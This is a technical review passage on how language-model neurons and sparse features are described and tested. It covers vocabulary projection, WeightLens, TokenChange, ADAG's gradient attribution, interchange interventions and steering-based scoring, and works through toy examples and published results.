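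Real unembeddings have directions that barely affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues split GPT-2 Small's unembedding into 768 directions, ranked by how strongly each affects the logits, and found that the strength dropped to almost zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the few directions after that. To test whether these neurons act through the normalisation scale, the researchers set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error, first normally and then with the scale frozen. Freezing the scale substantially changed this effect for six entropy neurons, removing most of it for some, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in seven models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B.

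The input side can be quite specific. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens, neuron 2378 in the last layer became much more active on the second copy, where the model can predict the next token with near certainty. Stopping the neuron from rising above its average on the first copy cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Switching off three attention heads that continue repeated text brought the neuron's activation back close to its level on the first copy. On ordinary text the neuron seems to act as a hedge. It slightly raises the error where the model is right and prevents large errors where the model is confidently wrong. A fair description therefore needs both "fires on repeated text" and "makes the model less sure", and a list of tokens would show neither. The second part may be too simple, as Gurnee and colleagues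 saw cases where raising the activation of the entropy neuron they studied made the model more confident.

Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the plain token frequencies, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. These neurons change the logits directly, but an explainer given the 50 tokens that such a neuron promotes most would get a list of rare tokens, which may well seem like noise.

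### Comparing input weights with output weights

All of these roles depend on the output weights alone. Gerstner and Schütze instead compared a gated neuron's output weights with both of its input vectors, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This threshold is permissive, but two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of OLMo-7B's residual stream, would almost never have a cosine near either cutoff.

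The scheme has six classes. The sign of the cosine with the gate doesn't matter, because flipping both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves the neuron unchanged. The shares are for OLMo-7B, computed from Gerstner and Schütze's counts.

| Class | Cosine of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ | Cosine of $w_{gate}$ and $w_{out}$, ignoring sign | What the neuron does | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the direction it detects | 0.07% |
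| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens a direction if the gate's direction is also present | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens a direction if the gate's direction is also present | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between | above 0.5 | adds or removes the gate's direction, depending on $w_{in}$ | 6.8% |
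| Orthogonal output | between | below 0.5 | writes something else | 54.6% |

The mix of neuron types changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they detect, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The last layers have fewer neurons that write along a direction they detect, and these are often depletion or proportional change neurons. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze tested, the median cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. The proportions of each type vary between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, and in one middle layer of OLMo-1B 17% are conditional depletion neurons. In GPT-2, which has no gates, the depletion-like neurons are instead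 mostly in the early layers.

The table doesn't show the share of neurons whose two sides agree, for two reasons. First, a neuron that strengthens what it detects can still fire on text that doesn't mention what it detects. One conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B detects "well" in the residual stream and promotes "well", but its strongest activation is on the word "Oh", where the model already has "well" as a likely next word. A description from activating text would be about "Oh". Second, vectors at right angles can have related meanings. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, yet both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so both can pick out the same token. Neuron 4101 in layer 29 counts as orthogonal output, but its two sides are about the same subject. Both of its input vectors respond to "YouTube", while its output suppresses "YouTube" and promotes "views" and "channels".

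Gerstner and Schütze suspect that conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers add related facts to the residual stream, such as "Dublin" when it contains "Ireland", and that depletion neurons remove information the final prediction doesn't need. They had not yet tested this by ablation. They chose their case studies from the last few layers because they expected those neurons to be easy to interpret.

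### WeightLens

The methods so far describe the output side, or the relation between the two sides. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to describe both sides from weights. Their method, WeightLens, works on the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Each feature has an input vector and an output vector, like a plain neuron, but usually has fewer unrelated triggers.

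WeightLens goes through the layers in order and treats each feature as follows:

1. It multiplies the feature's input vector by the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector of every token, to see which tokens would activate the feature directly. It also projects the output vector onto the vocabulary. In both lists it keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 standard deviations above the average for GPT-2, or 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
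2. It compares the feature's input vector with the output vectors of all features in earlier layers. If an earlier feature's score is more than 3 standard deviations out, WeightLens adds that feature's tokens to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards those that don't activate the feature. It then merges forms of the same word, such as "prepare" and "preparing". The promoted tokens are an optional second half of the description, and nothing in the method checks them.

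WeightLens runs the model only on single tokens, and it needs neither a corpus nor an explainer. Its second step, which follows a feature's connections to earlier features, can find input tokens that direct projection misses. For example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on "all", but its direct projection gives "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". Its strongest connection to an earlier feature is to one in layer 18 whose projection gives "All", "all" and "ALL".

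To grade the descriptions, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used four scores between 0 and 1, with a language model as judge. Clarity is high if texts written from the description activate the feature strongly. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on natural text that fits the description, and purity if it activates on little else. Faithfulness measures whether changing the activation changes how often the described concept turns up in the model's output. They compared WeightLens with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions, and with their own descriptions written from 15 strongly activating examples per feature. They tested about 250 features in each of ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, and averaging over those layers gives these results:

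| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens, activating tokens only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Own descriptions from activating examples | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens scores better on clarity but worse on purity, which makes sense because it finds single tokens and misses triggers that depend on context. For example, one feature fires on Python code for drawing plots. WeightLens finds a strong connection to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but these words don't activate the plotting-code feature without the surrounding code, so the third step discards them and keeps "receptor".

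The first three scores measure only the input side, so adding the promoted tokens could hardly improve them, and it lowered clarity. Faithfulness is the only output-side score, and it is close to zero for every method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small effect that any single transcoder feature has on the model. These results provide very little evidence about whether the output half of a WeightLens description is correct.

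WeightLens also describes only some of a model's features. It found validated tokens for 58.8% of them in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues limit their claim that it matches or beats the other methods to features that don't depend on context, which in Gemma and Llama are least common in the middle layers. The method also doesn't carry over directly to SAEs.

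### What the token lists miss

Vocabulary projection is least readable in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that its descriptions predicted a feature's effect on the output worse in those layers and gradually better in later ones. The choice of matrix may be part of the problem. For neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze sometimes got clearer lists by using the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix. One neuron that activates on "Egypt" promotes the ending "ian" according to the unembedding matrix, but projecting with the embedding matrix shows "Egypt" in all three of its weight vectors. They note that these were quick checks on hand-picked neurons, but the results fit the idea that early layers still work with something close to the original token vectors.

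A second problem is that projection leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose main effect seems to be switching off an attention head, one of the parallel units that copy information between tokens. A head must spread a fixed total of attention over the text so far, and if it puts all of it on the marker that opens the text, it copies almost nothing. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the output from attending to that marker is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the positive activations of one neuron in layer 4 from the input of a head in layer 5, the head paid less attention to the marker and its output grew. A list of tokens would not reveal this effect, but they did find the neuron from weights, by multiplying its output weights with the weights that the head uses to direct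 its attention. This method requires knowing which later part of the model to compare the neuron with.

Finally, the lists can only contain tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their output-side methods may struggle with features that are hard to put into words, such as positional features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the first three layers of GPT-2 Medium whose activation depends on a token's position in the text rather than its content. Projection would still return 50 top tokens for such a neuron, and an explainer model would probably find a theme in them.

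## What can be learned by changing or tracing a neuron's activation?

Vocabulary projection leaves out what later layers do with a neuron's output, so measuring the neuron's full effect on the predictions requires running the model. One way is to set the activation to a chosen value and record how the predictions change. Another is to leave the activation unchanged and trace how much each earlier word contributed to it and how much it contributed to each later prediction.

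### Clamping an activation

TokenChange, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, describes a neuron or SAE feature by what happens when somebody turns it up. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and record the logit of every vocabulary token at every position.
2. Run it again on the same excerpts with the unit's activation clamped, which means fixed at one value whatever the text.
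3. For each vocabulary token, average the change in its logit over all positions and excerpts.
4. Give the 20 tokens at the top of this ranking and the 20 at the bottom to an explainer model (GPT-4o mini), which writes the description.

TokenChange and vocabulary projection can give different results when there is a later layer. Suppose the toy neuron, with input weights (1, 0, 0) and output weights (0, 0, 1.5), comes before a second ReLU neuron with input weights (0, 0, 1) and output weights (0, 2, 0). On the stream (0, 1, 0), neither neuron is active. Clamping the first at 2 adds 3 to "war". This gives the second an activation of 3, which adds 6 to "price". TokenChange would rank "price" first and "war" second, while projecting the first neuron's output weights gives only "war".

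On the stream (2, 1, 0), the first neuron already has an activation of 2, so clamping it at 2 changes nothing. Most units are inactive on most text, so on random excerpts TokenChange mainly measures a unit's effect where it would not normally fire. Someone who plans to steer with the unit needs this information, but an average over unrelated excerpts could hide an effect that depends on context.

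TokenChange and vocabulary projection often lead to similar descriptions, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues left TokenChange out of their manual comparison. For feature 5635, which promotes "week" and "year" after words like "Election", the TokenChange description covers time periods, particularly weeks and weekends, with a stray mention of programming templates. The two methods differ more for feature 1450 of the same SAE. GPT-4o mini described it as relating to self-reflection, purpose and generalisation in literature or philosophy when given the tokens from vocabulary projection. When given the tokens from TokenChange, it described the feature as relating to the term "general", which is probably more accurate.

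Neither kind of description shows whether a feature promotes or suppresses tokens, a simplification that Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. The explainer gets the top and bottom tokens as one list, so a feature that makes "week" more likely and one that makes it less likely could both be described as "time periods".

They also estimate that describing all MLP features of Gemma-2 2B with TokenChange takes about 400 times less computation than searching 25,000 excerpts of 128 tokens for activating text. That estimate looks wrong, because it allows for only about eight runs over the 32 excerpts, and each unit needs its own clamped run. Running TokenChange on the model's nearly 240,000 MLP neurons would process about 245 million tokens, compared with 3.2 million for the search. TokenChange takes little computation for a handful of units. Describing the whole model with it would take less than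 a search through ten billion tokens like the one Choi and colleagues ran, but more than the small search.

### Tracing an activation in both directions

Clamping shows what a neuron does at a chosen activation, but not why the neuron was active in a particular text or how much it mattered there. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures both for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ADAG is a program from Transluce and Stanford that finds the neurons behind a model's answer, groups them and describes each group automatically.

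Both measures use gradients. The gradient of one quantity with respect to another is the rate at which the first changes when the second changes by a tiny amount. Let $x_i$ be the starting vector of the $i$-th token of the text, $a$ the neuron's activation at some token, and $\ell_j$ the logit of candidate next token $j$ at the position where the model gives its answer. The input attribution of token $i$ and the output contribution to candidate $j$ are

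$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = a\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial a}.$$

The first estimates how much of the activation came from token $i$, and the second estimates how much of the logit came from the activation. ADAG computes the second for the five candidates with the highest logits.

These shares would be exact if the model only added vectors and multiplied them by constants, but real models also contain attention, normalisation and functions such as Swish. An earlier paper by the same team, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), deals with this problem using a method called RelP. For each text, RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation scale and the effect of Swish as constants, fixed at their values on that text. This changes the gradients but not the model's predictions.

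RelP needs one more rule for the product in a gated neuron. The gated toy neuron had gate weights (1, 0, 0), linear input weights (0, 1, 0) and an activation of 1.76 on the stream (2, 1, 0). Since Swish(2) is 0.88 × 2, RelP treats Swish as multiplication by 0.88, and the activation becomes 0.88 × trade × price, where each word stands for its entry in the stream. The gradient for "trade" is 0.88 × 1, which gives 1.76 when multiplied by the entry 2. The same calculation for "price" also gives 1.76, so the total is 3.52, twice the activation, because each factor is credited with the whole product. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, which leaves 0.88 for each word.

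The neuron's output weights are (0, 0, 1.5), so each unit of activation raises the logit of "war" by 1.5. With an activation of 1.76, the output contribution is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. This is exactly how much the neuron raised that logit, since nothing comes after the neuron.

### Causes and effects at a distance

Activating examples mark the token where a neuron fired, and vocabulary projection shows what the neuron would promote at that same token. Arora and colleagues call the assumption that this local information is enough to describe a neuron "locality bias", and they tested it for both input-side and output-side descriptions.

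To study the input side, the researchers picked 128 random neurons from each layer. For each neuron, they searched 1,000 web documents, cut to 128 tokens, for the 20 excerpts that activated it most strongly at either end of its range. They then computed the share of input attribution that went to the nearest preceding tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and nearby text explained less and less of it in later layers.

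This result is weaker for the late layers, where most of the attribution went to the special token that opens every text, probably because idle attention heads put their weight on it. Arora and colleagues excluded this token from the analysis, so in those layers the finding covers only the smaller, remaining part of the attribution.

For the output side, they took 100 documents and computed how much every neuron contributed to the logit of the word that actually came next, at every position. Then they found the token where each layer's top contributor fired. In the first layer, more than half of these neurons fired at an earlier token than the one from which the model made the prediction, and attention carried their effect forward. Early neurons therefore often affect predictions several words away, which a projection at the token where the neuron fires can't show. This test covers only the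 strongest contributor in each layer, which may not be typical of the rest.

### An explainer and a scorer for each side

ADAG describes groups of neurons, which it forms by comparing both their inputs and their outputs. Arora and colleagues often saw neurons with similar input attributions but opposite contributions to the output. To keep such neurons apart, ADAG computes the similarity of two neurons' input attributions and the similarity of their output contributions, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72. An input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.8 give 0, although the two neurons respond to nearly the same words. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% when the researchers joined the attributions and contributions into one list and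 used a standard clustering algorithm.

ADAG then writes two descriptions of each group, one for the input side and one for the output side. Input attributions have the same format as activating examples, one number per token, so ADAG reuses the fine-tuned explainer and simulator that Choi and colleagues built. The explainer writes a description from texts with the most important tokens marked, and the simulator predicts each token's attribution from that description.

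Output contributions need a different method, because they concern words that are not in the text. For a question about the capital of Texas, the candidate words are "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". The explainer, here Claude Haiku 4.5, receives each question with its candidates and their contributions, rescaled to whole numbers from −10 to 10, and writes a description. The same model then receives only the description, the questions and the candidates, and predicts the contributions. On both the input and output sides, the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score.

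Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with human ones on eight groups of neurons that people had put together by hand for a question about Dallas. One expert annotator described each group from the same evidence the models had, and the same scorers graded all the descriptions.

| Group | Input side, human | Input side, model | Output side, human | Output side, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
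| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The human and the models did equally well on the input side, but on the output side the model won seven times and tied once. This comparison favours the model, because it had 20 attempts at each description, of which the highest-scoring was kept, and because Claude Haiku graded its own descriptions alongside those of a single human. The extra attempts probably don't explain the whole lead, since the models also had 20 attempts on the input side and did no better than the human there. A person may find it harder to summarise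 a long list of candidate words with positive and negative numbers than a text with marked words.

These descriptions are also narrower than the labels in a neuron database. They cover what a group of neurons did on one set of questions about state capitals, and the same neurons may do other things in other contexts.

### From Dallas to Austin

The question behind the eight groups is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had found transcoder features for both steps in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues then looked for the same steps in the plain neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose labels in Choi's database seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas",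 "say a capital" and "say Austin".

To check the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by its own factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six interventions changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Intervening on the "state" group didn't change the top answer, although one of its six neurons has a label about statehood. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has a label about words ending in "un", with no mention of Texas or Austin.

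Arora and colleagues then used ADAG to do the same job without a human. ADAG sorted the neurons from the whole set of capital questions into 64 groups and labelled them, and the researchers set each group's activations to zero. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%.

| Label of the ablated group | Most likely answers after ablation |
|---|---|
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
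| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |
| Hawaii Hilo | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.6% |

In the first result, removing the neurons labelled as promoting the first token of a capital's name left the model able to get from Dallas to Texas, but it did not go on to the capital. The second result also fits its label, since the model no longer identified the right state. The "not" in the third label marks neurons that suppress an answer, and removing them made "Austin" more likely.

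The labels predict less well on the other two questions for which the paper gives results. When the answer was Sacramento, ablating "Los Angeles California" left the probability of "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so this group mattered far less than its counterpart, "Dallas Texas", did on the Dallas question. When the answer was Atlanta, ablating "not[southern capitals]" should have made "Atlanta" more likely if its label were accurate. It lowered the probability to 26.6%, while ablating groups unrelated to Georgia, such as one for Massachusetts, left it at about 34%. Arora and colleagues write that the labels are accurate, which holds for the Dallas question but is too generous as a claim about all three.

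The researchers also used ADAG on a prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice, and found that weakening or strengthening certain groups of neurons changed how often it did so.

### One neuron in full

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest attribution of the four "say a capital" neurons. Arora and colleagues write it as L23/N8079−, where the minus sign means that the relevant activations are negative. When its activation is negative, the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its vocabulary projection.

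The neuron's label, "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", is based on text that activates it. The label correctly describes where the neuron tends to fire, but not what the neuron does there. In ordinary text, a capital often follows a phrase like "the capital of Texas is", so a neuron that helps the model name capitals would often be active on "is".

The test questions show the gap. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model names the capital right after a colon. The question contains the word "is", but before the word "capital", where nothing yet indicates that the question is about capitals. The neuron most likely affects the answer at the end of the prompt, where there is no "is".

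Arora and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, on each of 50 questions of the same form. A factor of 0 turns the neuron off and 1 leaves it unchanged. At each factor, they recorded the probabilities of the capital ("Austin"), the state ("Texas") and the city in the question ("Dallas"). Over this range, the most probable answer changed from the capital to the state for most questions. The change presumably happened as the factor fell towards 0, since removing ADAG's group for capital names had the same result.

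So a single neuron can determine which of two facts the model gives. The experiment also clarifies the neuron's role beyond the name "say a capital". When the neuron is steered away from its normal activation, the model still answers with the right state, so the neuron seems to promote the capital over the state's name after the model has identified the state. A fuller description would be something like "active where a state capital is due, and makes the model name the capital instead of the state".

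This neuron isn't typical, because the researchers chose it for having the highest attribution in a hand-picked group. They put it in that group because its label contains the word "capital". The label was enough to find the neuron, but someone who knew only the label could hardly have predicted that the answer would change to "Texas".

### Where gradients and interventions disagree

Tracing takes much less computation than intervening, because one backward pass through the model gives the attributions of all neurons. Arora and colleagues tested whether changing the neurons that tracing selects affects the model's output. They used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the Llama 3.1 8B base model should prefer "are" to "is", and ranked all neurons by attribution. When they left about 200 top neurons alone and fixed every other neuron at its average, the model kept nearly all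 of its preference for the right verb. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two activations, which should help it handle curved functions. However, it needed ten backward passes and picked worse sets of neurons in almost all settings.

This is good evidence that tracing finds the right few hundred neurons out of several hundred thousand. It doesn't show that a single neuron's output contribution equals the effect of removing it, and the two can differ for several reasons.

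A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can mispredict the effect of ablation, which is a large one. Take the plain toy neuron again, with activation 2 on the stream (2, 1, 0), which becomes (2, 1, 3). A later ReLU neuron has input weights (−1, 0, 1) and output weights (0, 1, 0), so it compares "war" with "trade". Its activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and it adds 1 to "price". Each unit of the toy neuron's activation adds 1.5 to "price" through this later neuron, so the toy neuron's output contribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. But setting the toy neuron to zero lowers the later neuron's input to −2, so its activation stops at zero and the logit of "price" drops by only 1. A gradient can also underestimate an effect, because the gradient through a later neuron that is off is zero, even if a larger change would switch it on.

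RelP also leaves out some effects by design. It holds the attention weights constant, so it would miss the neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium, which acts by changing where an attention head attends. It holds the normalisation scale constant too, so entropy neurons, which make a model less confident by changing that scale, would get an output contribution close to zero. Clamping and ablation include both effects because they rerun the whole model.

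Some neurons have a high attribution, but removing them changes almost nothing. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues ablated 25 groups of neurons that had passed the attribution cutoff, and in 22 cases the probability of "Austin" stayed at 94% or more. Part of the reason may be that ADAG traces the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises all five by the same amount gets a high attribution but barely changes the probabilities of the five answers.

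Ablation can also understate an effect. When the model is already 96.5% sure of "Austin", ablating a group that supports the answer may barely change that probability, and other groups that promote the same answer may compensate. A rise from 96.5% to 98.4% more than doubles the odds, from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1, even though it looks negligible as a percentage.

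## Do labels taken from activating text say what the neuron does?

The label of neuron 8079 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct didn't indicate that changing the neuron's activation would make the model name a state instead of its capital. Researchers had picked that single neuron for its large effect, but tests on larger numbers of labels mostly had similar results. A label can describe the text that activates a neuron fairly well and still poorly predict what happens when someone changes the activation. Some of the labels also describe the activating text incorrectly, which makes the results harder to interpret.

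### Labels on new text

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL's neurons. They drew these at random from the about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6% of the model's neurons. They treated each description as a strict claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on text that fits the description and on no other text.

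For each neuron, they built two sets of sentences. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the description. This gave them two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{words that fit and activate}}{\text{words that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{words that fit and activate}}{\text{words that activate}}.$$

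Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. So more than a third of the words that fit a label left the neuron inactive, and half of the words that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. The labels still did far better than labels paired with random neurons, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56 compared with 0.00.

A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that did not activate it had no "on" before them. Another, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about as active on big and major changes as on small or minor ones. Most of the words that activated a neuron without fitting its label formed a coherent concept unrelated to the label.

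Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could score 0.8 or more. The simulation score came from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The wrong half of the label can lower the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that happening is about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly look perfect, although its precision is 0.5. Among the 300 sampled neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, but a correlation would be hard to detect because all of these neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1.

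### Swapping activations between two texts

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that neuron's activation for anything related to the concept. To test for use, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions, in which a neuron takes on the activation it has in a different text. For a neuron with the label "years", the test goes as follows:

1. Choose a prompt with a slot for a word that fits the label, such as "The year after Y is", and check that the model always completes it correctly.
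2. Run the model on a source text, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the model on a base text, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else alone.
4. Look at the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001, as it did for the source. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

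In symbols, a swap succeeds if

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

where $b$ is the base text, $s$ the source text, $z$ the neuron's activation on $s$, and $\tau$ reads off the model's answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of text pairs for which this holds. Huang and colleagues used 256 pairs per task. In the first 24 layers, they swapped the activation at the word that fits the label, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt.

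The swap test succeeds in only one direction for the toy neuron, which fires on "trade" and promotes "war". Suppose the base is the stream (0, 1, 0), on which the model answers "price", and the source is (2, 1, 0), on which the neuron's activation is 2 and the model answers "war". Setting the neuron's activation to 2 in the base gives (0, 1, 3), so the answer changes to "war" and the swap succeeds. If we exchange the two texts, the neuron's activation in (2, 1, 0) becomes 0, but the model answers "trade" instead of "price" because the stream still contains the 2 for "trade". The accuracy over both pairs is therefore 50%.

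The interchange intervention therefore gives the label "trade" some support here, even though the neuron promotes "war". It tests whether the labelled concept affects the answer through this neuron, not whether the label describes what the neuron promotes. A neuron with a correct label can also fail the test, because the rest of the model may carry the same information.

### Is the concept spread over many neurons?

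Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the label predicted. Even correct labels might give this result if the model spreads each concept over many neurons. The researchers also tested sets of neurons, so we can check this explanation.

They grouped labels about the same concept, so that "numerical values related to quantity" and "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" both counted as numbers. Six concepts covered about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the model's neurons. Each had two tasks. For locations, one task was to complete "The capital of Canada is", and for numbers, one was to convert miles to kilometres. The researchers then ranked neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them, together:

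- by the simulation score of GPT-4's label for the concept
- by how much more active the neuron was on the concept's words than on other words in the test texts
- at random

When the researchers swapped every neuron, the answers changed as expected in all tasks. Swapping the first layer had an especially strong effect, whereas swapping middle and later layers had an effect only when several consecutive layers were swapped together. Ranking neurons by measured activation identified the important ones quickly. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. Ranking them by labels did about as well as random choice in every task except numbers, where it beat random choice but still did far worse than ranking by measured activation.

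The reply therefore explains why single neurons failed, but not why the labelled sets did. If the labels had correctly identified the neurons that share a concept, swapping those neurons should have had more effect than swapping a random set of the same size.

The comparison is unfair to the labels in some tasks, though. Only 0.3% of the labels are about time expressions and 0.1% about plurals, while the smallest set contained 1% of the neurons. Unless such labels were concentrated in the tested layers, most neurons in these sets had labels about something else, so the ranking was bound to look random. The labels did best on numbers, which was also the fairest test because 13% of the labels are about them. But they did no better than chance on verbs, even though 9% of the labels are about verbs, which is enough for a reasonable test.

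The ranking by measured activation also uses only input-side information, the text on which a neuron is active, and it predicted the effect of the swaps well. So this experiment shows that GPT-4's labels left out much of the information in the activations, probably in part because each label covers only some of a neuron's triggers. It doesn't show that a neuron's input side is unrelated to its role in the model. Measured activation also had an advantage because the researchers computed it on the test texts themselves.

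Huang and colleagues caution against extending their results to newer architectures. Arora and colleagues changed the answers to most of their questions about capitals by scaling neuron 8079 alone, so single neurons can matter in newer models.

### Scoring a description by steered text

Interchange interventions require somebody to invent a task for every concept, which isn't practical for millions of SAE features. Paulo and colleagues instead score a description by whether it fits the text that the model writes while they steer the feature. The intervention score is

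$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{G}_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big],$$

where $z$ is the description, $x$ a prompt, $i$ a continuation that the model writes under the intervention and $g$ one that it writes normally. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a continuation followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and $p$ is the probability that it completes this sentence with the description.

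For example, suppose the description is "fruits" and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.001 after normal text and 0.02 after steered text (invented numbers). The score is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Subtracting the log probability after normal text prevents a description from getting credit merely for being a common phrase.

Strong steering can make this test too easy. If an intervention forces the model to repeat one word whatever the prompt, almost any scorer can work out what the feature promotes. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities $p$ and those under the intervention, $p_I$:

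$$\sigma(I) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

On the stream (0, 1, 0), the toy neuron is inactive, and the probabilities of "trade", "price" and "war" are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Setting its activation to 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.23, and setting it to 2 gives 0.98. To reach a target of 0.5, one would search between 1 and 2 by repeatedly halving the interval. Paulo and colleagues search this way for each feature until the divergence is within 10% of the target.

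For each feature, they took 30 excerpts in which it activates and cut each one off at the first token where it activates. They then raised the feature's activation from that token onward while the model generated up to eight more tokens. Unlike steering on random text, this steers the feature in contexts where it would normally be active.

One control replaced the SAE with an untrained one, whose 131,072 features are random directions. The other shuffled the descriptions across the real features. The real features with their own descriptions scored higher than either control, and their advantage over random features grew with stronger steering. Scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones, probably because later layers are closer to the output.

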